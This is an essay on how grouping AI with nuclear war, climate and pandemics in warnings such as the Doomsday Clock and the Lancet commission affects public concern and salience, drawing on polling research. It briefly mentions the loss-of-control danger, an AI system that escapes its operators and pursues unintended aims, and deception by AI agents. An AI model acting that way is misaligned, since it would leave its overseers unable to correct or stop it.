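# How broadening the category of technological catastrophe affects public attention to advanced AI risk

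## What does it mean to broaden the category, and how is attention measured?

Public warnings about man-made catastrophe began with one technology, the atomic bomb, and many of them now cover several. The clearest case is the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of Chicago bomb scientists founded in 1945. In 1947 it put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight meaning nuclear war, because the scientists thought little time remained to get atomic weapons under control. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists among the reasons nuclear arsenals, carbon dioxide, laboratory-made "mirror" bacteria, pathogens that AI might help to design, and disinformation.

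Advanced AI risk is the risk that highly capable AI causes catastrophe through loss of human control or through misuse. People who want the public to attend to it can warn of it alone, list it with nuclear war and pandemics, or link it to damage that AI already does. Broadening the category means widening what one warning, organisation or campaign covers. Whether broadening helps is largely a factual question, but it is hard to settle because "attention" can mean several things that do not rise and fall together.

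### Three ways to widen a warning

The simplest way to broaden the category is to add a threat to it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (reprinted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The statement grouped a new danger with older ones that readers already took seriously. Its signatories included the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

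A campaign can also add present harms to a catastrophic one. The Bulletin's 2026 statement does this when it mentions, a sentence apart, that chatbots tend to make things up and that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces use AI.

A campaign can also recast a technology as an amplifier of other threats. The list of catastrophes stays the same, but the technology is presented as making each one more likely or harder to stop. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the organisation described online information warfare in 2020 as a "threat multiplier" that weakened society's ability to deal with nuclear war and climate change. AI has a similar role in the 2026 statement, which says it may help someone design a pathogen and may spread so much falsehood that people cannot sensibly debate pandemics or the climate.

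Recasting can leave out the danger at the centre of most warnings about AI extinction, which is humans losing control of an AI system. The 2026 statement mentions AI throughout but does not mention this danger, so a reader could finish it much more worried about AI but no more worried about loss of control. A poll that asked only about "AI" would record this as a gain in concern.

### Present, catastrophic and existential

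Present harms are the damage AI does now or is about to do, such as bias, fraud, lost jobs, harm to children and the local effects of data centres. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills people or ruins lives on a global scale. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to nearly all future generations, and severity is imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Being unfairly refused a loan is personal and endurable. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be global and crushing, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, because Bostrom reserves that word for crushing harm to almost everyone who would ever live.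 A world that stagnated permanently would qualify as existential even without mass death.

Bostrom's arithmetic explains why some campaigners care so much about the distinction between these two very bad outcomes, which may look trivial to people outside the field. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet, which many people reject. But anyone who accepts it has a reason to resent the space a warning gives to smaller catastrophes.

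Philosophers disagree about exactly which catastrophes count as existential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost expected value and others on lost potential. Timing does not neatly separate present harms from catastrophic ones either, since an engineered plague next year would be both near and catastrophic. Researchers often speak of "near-term" and "long-term" AI problems, but Prunkl (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objects that these labels conflate four separate dimensions.

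### Concern and salience

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how worried they are that old dams will fail, and 700 say somewhat or very worried. The pollster then asks the same people to name the most important problem facing the country, with no list to choose from, and 20 name dams. These answers are consistent, because at least 680 people are worried about dams but think more about something else, perhaps rent or hospitals.

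The 70% measures concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked, while the 2% measures salience, which is how readily people name a threat unprompted or how high they rank it against other problems. Problems with high salience make up the public agenda, the short list that a public treats as important at a given time. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* that legislators decide what to work on partly from polls about that list. A campaign about dams could therefore raise concern from 70% to 85% and still not get legislators' attention.

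Unlike concern, salience also depends on how an issue compares with others. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003) broke the answer to the "most important problem" question into two parts: an issue's importance, which is how much a person cares about it, and its problem status, which is how far things are from what the person wants. In this model, the person names the issue for which the product of the two is largest.

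For example, a voter might assign an importance of 0.6 to AI and 0.4 to prices, and rate the trouble with AI at 3 out of 10 and the trouble with prices at 6. Multiplying importance by trouble gives AI a score of 1.8 and prices a score of 2.4, so she answers "prices", although she cares more about AI. If inflation then eases and the trouble with prices drops to 4, their score falls to 1.6 and she answers "AI", even though neither AI nor her opinion of it has changed.

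Something like this seems to happen in real polls. Wlezien tried to predict Gallup's American figures for 1973 to 2000 from the state of the economy and how much Americans disliked Russia. These two indicators accounted for about 68% of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign. The exact share deserves little weight, since it rests on 28 yearly figures and Wlezien had to reuse the 1994 Russia figure for every later year. But AI would mostly fall into this category, so mentions of it could rise in a year of peace and prosperity and fall in a recession, whatever AI campaigners did.

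### What each measure misses

George Gallup devised the open "most important problem" question in the 1930s, and it is still the usual measure of the public agenda. It has the advantage that the pollster suggests no answers, but its wording leads people to think about their own country and the present. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 Americans one of four versions of the question and recorded the first problem each person named.

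| Version of the question | Economy and unemployment | Global warming and the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| As in the row above, but with "serious" for "important" and "if nothing is done to stop it" added | 10% | 25% | 2% |

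A telephone survey two months later found the same pattern, with the environment at 2% on the standard wording and 21% on the longest. A larger online experiment then measured the effect of each wording change separately. Asking about the world instead of the country added about ten points to the environment's share, asking about the future added six, and including "if nothing is done to stop it" added two. Advanced AI risk is also worldwide and lies mostly in the future, so the standard question probably understates attention to it for the same reasons. Changing the wording may not raise its share much, however, since nuclear war is also a worldwide danger and stayed at or below 3% in every version.

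Pollsters also have to sort the answers into categories, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has none for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", so a person who fears extinction and a person who dislikes self-service tills could be counted together. Replacing "problem" with "issue" does not make the question a good measure of what people care about. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings, found the answers strikingly similar, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

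Other pollsters offer a list, which makes answers easy to sort, but a threat missing from the list scores zero whatever people think of it. Small changes in method can also look like changes in opinion. Until June 2025, respondents to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* first rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally. Since then they have picked from the whole list at once, so a jump in that month could easily be an artefact of the new method.

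Worry scales measure how worried a person is about one threat at a time, or how much they agree with a statement about it. They can detect changes in concern about threats that almost nobody would name unprompted. But respondents don't have to rank the threats, so a person can report being very worried about twenty of them. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, for example, a large majority of US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk, but they didn't have to say what should get less priority in exchange.

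Even experts rank AI risks differently when they rate severity than when they pick their top concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity but 8th when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because the experts rated severity only within their own fields but picked their top concerns from all 24 risks.

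Researchers also measure attention without surveys by counting things that people and institutions do, such as the share of news stories about a threat. *How to measure public demand for policies* argues for using this share where no suitable survey exists, partly because politicians themselves read the news to gauge the public mood, and proposes excluding what government officials say. But news coverage also reflects the choices of editors and press offices, and a raw count of stories that mention AI will include stories about share prices as well as stories about extinction.

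Search data are cheap and come weekly. Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, checked them against Gallup's question and found that Google searches could track the salience of fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism in the United States, but did less well on other issues. Search terms are also ambiguous. *Google trends* gives the example of "jobs", which also catches people looking for Steve Jobs. AI is probably close to the worst case, because many people who type a chatbot's name simply want to use it.

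Counts of social media posts have a similar weakness, and a few busy accounts can produce a large share of the posts. Legislative activity (bills, hearings and votes) is closer to what most campaigners want. But a bill needs only one sponsor, and lawmakers can act on lobbying that the public never hears about.

### Four things broadening might do

Crowding out occurs when attention to one threat falls because attention to another has risen. It assumes a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems a newspaper, a legislature or a public can attend to at once. The complaint that talk of AI extinction distracts from AI's present harms is a claim about crowding out. Opposite trends in attention to two threats are not enough to show it. When a poll records one answer per person, for example, a rise in the share naming the economy must lower the share naming something else. Better evidence would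 be an experiment in which half the participants read about climate change and then report less concern about AI than the other half.

Spillover is the reverse effect, where a rise in attention or concern for one threat causes a rise for another. The same experiment would detect spillover if the readers became more concerned about AI. Outside experiments, a common cause can be mistaken for spillover. A war fought with drones could make people more afraid of both nuclear weapons and AI in the same week, even if neither fear increased the other.

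Dilution is the weakening of a message or mission by weaker or less relevant additions. It can happen without any other threat gaining attention. To test for it, researchers can give one group a warning about AI catastrophe alone and another group the same warning with lesser harms added, then see whether the second group takes the catastrophe less seriously or forgets it sooner. In an organisation, dilution would mean that its demands about AI become vaguer as it takes on more subjects.

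People who deliberately broaden the category often hope to build a coalition, in which groups with different worries work for the same thing. Signatures on an open letter are weak evidence that this has happened. Stronger evidence would be a group that refused to join the narrow campaign, joined the broad one, and then brought votes, money or members to a measure that still bears on advanced AI risk. If the measure no longer bears on that risk, the coalition may have succeeded at something else.

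Several of these effects can occur together, because individuals, news media and institutions may respond differently. For example, a campaign might link the harm chatbots do to children with the danger of losing control of AI. Parents who hear about the chatbots might become more worried about AI in general, which is spillover among individuals. Newspapers might cover the harm to children in place of loss of control, which is crowding out in the media. Parents' groups and safety researchers might then back a bill requiring AI companies to publish their safety tests, and it might pass with the votes of legislators who had ignored the researchers on their own. Over that period, attention to advanced AI risk would appear to rise if measured by a worry scale but fall if measured by a count of headlines.

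## Why did the Doomsday Clock add climate change and AI?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept its Doomsday Clock since 1947 but has changed what the Clock stands for, often on known dates and for published reasons. Because of those changes, it is unclear how much readers can still learn from the Clock about any one threat.

### Who sets the Clock, and what it first measured

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock as a symbol of urgency for the first magazine cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's own history of the Clock. The hands first moved in 1949, when the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, changed seven minutes to three after the Soviet Union's first atomic test. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* that people began to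 read the Clock as a measurement only after that change.

Rabinowitch consulted colleagues but decided every move himself until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over, followed in 2008 by the Science and Security Board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists the panel's members in its 2026 statement. The chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist who also founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Other members include a climate modeller, a biodefence specialist, a former governor of California and a former head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Each year they consult a separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and agree on the Clock's time. They use no formula. "It's not a model spitting out a number," Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told the Washington Post, in a remark that Jonah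 Goldberg quotes in The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*.

For sixty years the Clock mostly followed nuclear news. It stood at 12 minutes to midnight in 1963, after the treaty that ended atmospheric tests, and at 17 in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts. But the published reasons always included other problems too. Agence France-Presse's *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) lists efforts to help poor nations among the reasons for the 1960 setting, and a widening gulf between rich and poor among those for 1980. The 1980 statement described an "accelerating drift toward world disaster in almost all realms of social activity" and cited "crises of resources" as one reason for moving the hands. The Bulletin did not settle until 2007 whether such problems mattered in themselves or only because they made nuclear war more likely.

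The magazine reported on climate change for decades before it was added to the Clock. Contributors were warning about man-made changes to the atmosphere by the early 1960s, and the 1978 cover story "Is Mankind Warming the Earth?" answered with an "unqualified yes".

### The question the board answered in 2007

In January 2007 the directors moved the Clock from seven minutes to five and, for the first time, gave climate change as a reason. North Korea had recently tested a nuclear weapon, and the United States and Russia still held about 26,000 between them. The directors called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They also decided to consider the life sciences and other emerging technologies. But Martin Rees, a Bulletin sponsor who was then president of the Royal Society, told reporters that nuclear weapons were still the "most catastrophic and immediate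 threat".

Bronson explained the decision in a 2023 essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. The Clock could measure how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation, or how close it was to destroying itself with any technology of its own making. In 1947 these were the same, because only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. By 2007 the board thought other technologies could too, and it chose the broader measure.

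Bronson's account also explains why the board could add AI after climate change. Because the clock measures the danger of self-destruction rather than of nuclear war alone, it can cover any invention that looks dangerous enough without the board having to redefine it each time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still describes its subjects this way, as linked by a belief "that because humans created them, we can control them". AI clearly fits that description, unlike an asteroid.

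Bronson conceded that the choice remains one of the organisation's most controversial and that it confuses some people. Climate has also been a reason to move the hands back. In 2010, the Bulletin made its only backward move since 1991, citing US-Russian arms talks and progress at the Copenhagen climate conference.

### How AI came in

The Bulletin made no comparable decision to add AI. Its history explains every move of the hands up to 2026 without mentioning AI in any of the explanations. AI fell within the emerging technologies that the board had agreed to consider in 2007, and the Bulletin's growing worry about false information also led it towards AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) said that nuclear risk "takes center stage" that January, but the board also warned about the misuse of information technology. A year later, in the Bulletin of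 the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), its president wrote that fact was becoming indistinguishable from fiction. This concern led the Bulletin to call online information warfare a "threat multiplier" in 2020.

By January 2025, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was discussing AI in several parts of its argument. In *Closer than ever* (2025), it warned that AI could help terrorists or governments design biological weapons and was making falsehoods easier to spread and harder to detect. It also noted that armed forces had used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and asked how far machines would be allowed to make military decisions, including nuclear ones. Yet the board did not name AI in its opening list of threats that year, which covered only nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and "a variety of emerging technologies". In January 2026, it added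 "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" to that list.

### AI in the 2026 statement

AI's share of the main Doomsday Clock statement rose only slightly with its promotion, from about 13% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. The 2026 statement has about 1,330 words, of which roughly 210 concern AI, 350 nuclear weapons and 230 climate change. The 2025 statement had about 880 words, of which about 110 concerned AI. Part of the increase comes from a list of requests to governments that the 2025 statement lacked.

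| Danger from AI | What the board wrote in 2026 | What it asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI could help design pathogens against which people have no effective defence | Cooperate on measures to make this less likely |
| Military use | The United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces | Discuss guidelines, above all for nuclear command and control |
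| False information | AI could speed up disinformation and make it harder to debate other threats | Nothing specific |
| Weak safety policy | The Trump administration revoked an executive order on AI safety | Nothing specific |
| Loss of human control over AI | Nothing | Nothing |

Both requests concern particular uses of AI. Neither would limit how capable a system may become or require its developer to test it before release. The board went a little further in its longer section on biology, where it wrote that AI models can now design working viruses, that the tools have few safeguards and that companies have little incentive to add any. It asked government and industry to "impose meaningful measures" but did not specify any.

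Loss of control is also missing from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' section *Disruptive technologies* (2026), although six of its nine paragraphs touch on AI. The closest passage responds to the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might become part of the systems advising that person. The board replied that even with a human making the final decision, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger." This worry is about people trusting software they do not understand, whereas researchers who warn of losing control mean an AI system that its operators cannot stop and that pursues aims they did not intend.

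The board did not explain the omission, but ignorance is an unlikely reason. In September 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* that Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Clock, had called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the atomic bomb project. When an interviewer mentioned researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, Holz was glad that the world could finally start to discuss such risks.

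### AI as a route to nuclear war

The Bulletin's later writing in 2026 has mostly linked AI to nuclear weapons, its oldest subject. On 16 July, more than a dozen Nobel laureates in Rome signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which discusses the start of the AI age alongside the world's failure to avoid living in fear of nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), the Bulletin's report on the event, describes an "AI-nuke nexus" that is eroding human control over existential decisions. It also describes a call for the public to mobilise before that control is gone. This comes closer to loss of control than anything in the January statement, though "AI-nuke nexus" ties the danger to nuclear weapons. Mecklin also edits the Clock statement.

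In October, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI does not have to be advanced to help cause a nuclear war. They wrote that current systems could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation, and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. In each case people would still make the fatal decision, but they would make it faster or with worse judgment.

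An argument like this could win over readers who find talk of superintelligence far-fetched, since they need only fear nuclear war and hasty leaders to accept it. But someone convinced by Slovic and Lin has a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command or to give leaders more time, and no new reason to worry about what an AI company is training. AI has also not displaced the other subjects covered by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose magazine issue *November 2026* (2026) opens with the future of climate science under President Trump.

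### One number for several threats

In January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, but readers can't tell from the new time whether the board thought AI risk had risen. If its members had privately scored each threat, nuclear danger might have accounted for all four seconds. Or they might have moved the Clock two seconds closer for nuclear weapons, one for climate change and three for biology, then two seconds back because AI had become safer.

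Private scores might not solve this even if the board published them, because the threats interact. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a nuclear crisis in a given year and a 5% chance that a crisis ends in war, which makes the yearly risk of war 0.5%. If worse diplomacy doubles the first figure and hasty use of AI doubles the second, the risk of war rises to 2%, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Either change alone would have added half a point. The remaining half point exists only because both happened, so arithmetic alone can't divide it between them. The board describes AI mainly as worsening other dangers, so much of AI's effect would fall into this shared part.

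The Clock can also stay still while one threat grows. In January 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and eight months after the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed the statement on extinction, it remained at 90 seconds to midnight. Someone who saw only that setting could not tell whether the board had dismissed the news about AI or had weighed it against better news elsewhere.

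In the accompanying text, the board does judge threats individually. In the 2026 section on biology, for instance, it wrote that the risk of harm from misuse of AI tools had increased over the past year. But many people see the number without the text and can easily supply their own reason for it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* presents the move to 85 seconds as a measure of how much fear of AI in nuclear decisions had grown. The board, however, had attributed the move to a "failure of leadership" on nuclear weapons, climate, biotechnology and AI together, and AI in nuclear command was part of one of its four requests.

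Bronson defends the combined measure on the grounds that it addresses a simple question, whether humanity is at greater risk today than at earlier moments in its history. A total suits that question. Comparing 2026, with its long list of threats, to 1953, when the Clock stood at two minutes to midnight on nuclear grounds alone, is fair if the other technologies posed almost no danger in 1953. In that case, it is correct to leave them out then and count them now. The total is useful to someone who wants to know how much danger the world is in, but of little use to someone deciding whether to work on AI or on missiles.

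### Timescales, a crowded dial and publicity

Wellerstein objects instead that midnight suits some catastrophes better than others, because it implies a hard stop. A nuclear war would leave many survivors, but it could begin and end within a day. Climate change unfolds over decades or centuries and has no single moment of destruction, so a rising temperature graph represents it better than a clock. Bronson granted the difference in speed but replied that climate change has gradations that nuclear war lacks, with rising seas already destroying some low-lying islands, and that both threats demand action by many countries at once. The need for joint action is a good reason for one organisation to work on both threats, but a weaker reason to put them on the same clock.

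AI makes the mismatch worse because its own dangers unfold at different speeds. Large amounts of false information would damage public debate over years, whereas an engineered pathogen could spread in weeks. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack. It likens today's AI threat to nuclear winter, the slower aftermath of a nuclear war, and warns that the sudden-attack comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

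The Clock also has little room left to signal new alarm. In 1991 the board moved the hands seven minutes in one step, beyond the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn. The moves since 2020 have been 20 seconds, 10, one and four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 27 resets, nine of them after January 2007, and eight of those nine were towards midnight. Wellerstein wrote in 2023 that a Clock counting in milliseconds might seem farcical. This is a practical problem for a recent addition such as AI, because any future alarm about it has to fit into the remaining 85 seconds, which it shares with every other threat.

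The board answered this objection in its 2025 statement, when it moved the hands one second. It wrote that the world was already so close to the edge that even a move this small should count as a sign of extreme danger. That message is clear enough, but it abandons a stable scale, since in 1984 the board moved the hands a whole minute to report that the arms race was accelerating.

Goldberg thinks the Clock was never a measurement. He compares it to a mechanic who insists for 76 years that a car is between 17 minutes and 90 seconds from breaking down. He calls it the most successful "pseudo-event" since the invention of radio, using the historian Daniel Boorstin's term for something people stage to get it reported. In his view, the board presents political opinions as if they had the authority of science, and physicists have no special insight into whether Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear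 weapon.

The Bulletin accepts part of this criticism. It calls the Clock a metaphor, and Bronson described it as a judgement among experts about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk. The comparison with the mechanic applies only to forecasts, and the Clock is not one, although people understandably hear "seconds to midnight" as a countdown. The two sides barely disagree about publicity. The Bulletin describes itself as "at our core" a media organisation, and it wants the annual announcement to get newspapers to write about catastrophe. Whether that coverage draws attention to AI depends on which catastrophe the newspapers write about.

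### What the headlines pick out

Bronson wrote that any movement of the Clock's hands attracts considerable international attention, but no published study seems to have counted the resulting news stories or sorted them by threat. The available headlines are too few and too haphazardly chosen to estimate what percentage of stories mention each threat.

Goldberg listed six Doomsday Clock headlines from January 2023, by CNN, NPR, the Associated Press, the Express, the New York Times and ABC News. Five announced that doom was near without giving a cause, while the Associated Press named the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, the Associated Press headline, *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026), also listed climate change and AI, in that order. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) cited unregulated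 AI and "mirror life" but not nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'85 Seconds to Midnight'* (2026) named President Trump. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) and Levy's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gave no cause.

The same announcement therefore produced headlines about AI, headlines about Trump and headlines that named no particular threat. Including AI on the list can bring it to the attention of readers who came for news about nuclear weapons, and at least two editors put it in their headlines. But editors decided how prominent to make it, and neither headline made clear whether the danger was a pathogen, a deepfake or a machine beyond human control.

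The number also stays in the news after the announcement. Eight months later, 凤凰网 reported Holz's remarks under a headline that described humanity as "only 85 seconds" from extinction and AI as the atomic bomb of this era. Someone who saw only that headline would naturally take the 85 seconds as a measure of the danger from AI, although the board had also based the figure on nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

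## How have other organisations and governments changed the scope of their warnings?

In the early 1980s Common Cause, an American group that campaigned for honest government, took up nuclear weapons, although the subject had no clear place in its charter. A large movement against the arms race had drawn public attention to defence, and the group's leaders believed that joining in would help it grow. Meyer and Imig (1993) report in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that it did. The Bulletin's board, by contrast, gave reasons of principle for adding climate change to the Doomsday Clock. Most organisations that widen a warning probably act both on principle and from a wish to grow.

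### Why organisations take on new threats

Meyer and Imig study pressure groups by sector, meaning all the groups with broadly similar policy concerns. In their account, a sector grows and shrinks in a cycle. A new problem or a change of policy alarms people, some of them protest, and the press takes notice. Money and members follow, so new groups form and old ones turn to the popular issue. Once the sector is crowded, groups need to specialise to stand out from their allies. Then public attention moves on, funding shrinks, and groups either fold or moderate their demands to keep their remaining funders and political access.

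If this is right, a group broadens when another group's issue is gaining prominence and narrows when too many others have done the same. One would expect nuclear and climate groups to add AI once it starts to attract donors, and AI groups to look for niches as their number grows. Funders matter a great deal because, as Meyer and Imig point out, nearly all public interest groups appeal to the same well-educated middle classes and the same few foundations and government departments.

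Their theory of the cycle is more developed than their evidence for it. They took founding dates from national directories for 196 American groups in five sectors: poverty, civil rights, animal rights, child welfare and consumer protection. Of these, 133 had formed after 1965, when the federal government was expanding its social programmes. If founding a group depended mostly on having a talented organiser, the dates should have been scattered at random across the century. But the sample leaves out groups that had folded by 1989, so it overstates the share founded in later decades.

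The explanation is also hard to test, because it can account for both a fall and a rise in new groups. Meyer and Imig attribute a drop in new anti-poverty, civil rights and child welfare groups to the Reagan administration's attack on their funding, and a later recovery to anger at the same administration's hostility. More important for this section, founding dates show when new groups appear, not when existing ones change their remit, and none of the five sectors deals with weapons or technology. The paper offers little on changes of remit beyond the story of Common Cause.

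The older anti-nuclear groups fit the theory unevenly. Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961 to explain what nuclear war would do to people's health, and the group took on environmental health and climate change after the Cold War. It seems to have been looking for a new subject, although doctors who already saw themselves as protecting public health had good reason to take on these issues anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists had little need to broaden, because it grew out of a 1968 statement by academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted research to move from weapons to environmental and social problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Ted Turner and Sam Nunn founded in 2001, worked on biological weapons from early on, despite its name. So a long list of subjects is poor evidence that an organisation has drifted from its original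 purpose.

### One category for many threats

Bostrom made the most influential case for grouping these dangers together. His 2002 paper set out the category of existential risk, which classifies dangers by their outcome rather than their cause. The category includes nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroids and badly programmed superintelligence, which specialists in different fields had worried about separately. Bostrom argued that these dangers also call for the same attitude, because humanity cannot learn to avoid extinction by trial and error.

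This placed AI among the great catastrophes two decades before most people had used a chatbot. The category covers many causes but only severe harms, as does the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. That one-sentence statement lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leaves out bias, fraud and lost jobs. The Center presented it as a way to help people voice worries about the most severe risks that they might otherwise find hard to raise. The statement did not specify how AI would cause extinction, which made it easier to sign and easier for people to agree with for different reasons.

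Universities and governments now organise work around the category too. Bronson, of the Bulletin, co-wrote the opening history in a book on existential risk edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Daniel Holz describes a summer programme that has taken more than 100 students since 2022. Their topics have included how to deter a nuclear-capable Iran and how to detect deception in AI agents. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led RAND (2024), a research institute, to assess six threats together: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Governments have a practical reason to group these threats, because much of the planning for food and power after a disaster is the same whatever caused it.

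### Nobel laureates and a medical journal

In 2025 a group of Nobel laureates issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. In July 2026 laureates signed a declaration in Rome that also covers AI. Its full title also mentions "new digital protocols" and "emerging models of digital development", according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. The signatories justified the addition by analogy, as they wanted to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*).

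Readers can get quite different ideas of what the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons asks for. *Rom*, Bartonitschek's report for the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, describes some 200 scientists, politicians and church representatives calling for binding rules on AI, with decisions about war and nuclear weapons left to humans. The organisers' invitation to the public, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, makes a much smaller request, asking people to urge "the disarming of AI-enabled nuclear systems".

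The Lancet, a medical journal, went further in October 2026, when a commission it had set up named two threats that could end humanity this century: nuclear war leading to global famine, and malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons. Christopher Murray, who directs the health statistics institute IHME, co-chairs the commission. When it was announced in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, IHME's *Tackling global health threats* (2022) did not name AI. It listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, and left room for other threats that might emerge.

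The final list has 17 threats. In *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the other co-chair, Natalia Kanem, called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive" and said this was why obesity and low educational attainment appeared alongside nuclear war. This was possible because of new expertise from health statisticians, who use a common unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission compared plausible best and worst futures for each threat and counted the difference in DALYs from 2025 to 2100. The difference for obesity was 23 billion DALYs. For comparison, COVID-19 caused the loss of about half a billion.

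Extinction can rank low when threats are compared in a common unit such as DALYs. Suppose everyone died in 2070, and eight billion people each lost 30 healthy years before 2100. The loss would be 240 billion DALYs. The commission's report cites forecasts that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% (from people with a record of accurate predictions) or 3% (from AI specialists). The expected loss is then about 1 billion or 7 billion DALYs, both well below the figure for obesity. This arithmetic is rough, and it leaves out everyone who would have lived after 2100, on whom Bostrom's argument rests. But it shows why the decision to put extinction threats in their own tier, at the top of a pyramid, mattered so much, since AI might have come somewhere in the middle of a single ranked list.

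At least one news outlet, Common Dreams, followed the pyramid's ranking in its headline, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), which named the two threats in the top tier and none of the other 15. The forecasts were already old, since they came from a tournament held in 2022. Anderson contrasted them with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

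Most lists of catastrophic risks now include AI, but the danger they cover varies. The Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026, for example, includes AI only for its use in military decisions, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025).

| Warning | Threats listed with AI | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Pandemics, nuclear war | Extinction, by no stated route |
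| RAND, 2024 | Nuclear war, pandemics, climate, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets | Its use and development in general |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026 | Climate, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids | Military decision-making |
| Rome declaration, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | An arms race, and machines deciding on war |
| Lancet commission, 2026 | Nuclear war in the top tier, 15 others below | Malicious use |

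An AI system escaping its operators' control would fit under the first two rows, but only with difficulty under the others. The commission's choice is especially odd because it cites forecasts of extinction driven by AI but names the threat as people misusing AI. A reader who trusts the Lancet would conclude that the extinction risk from AI comes from bad actors.

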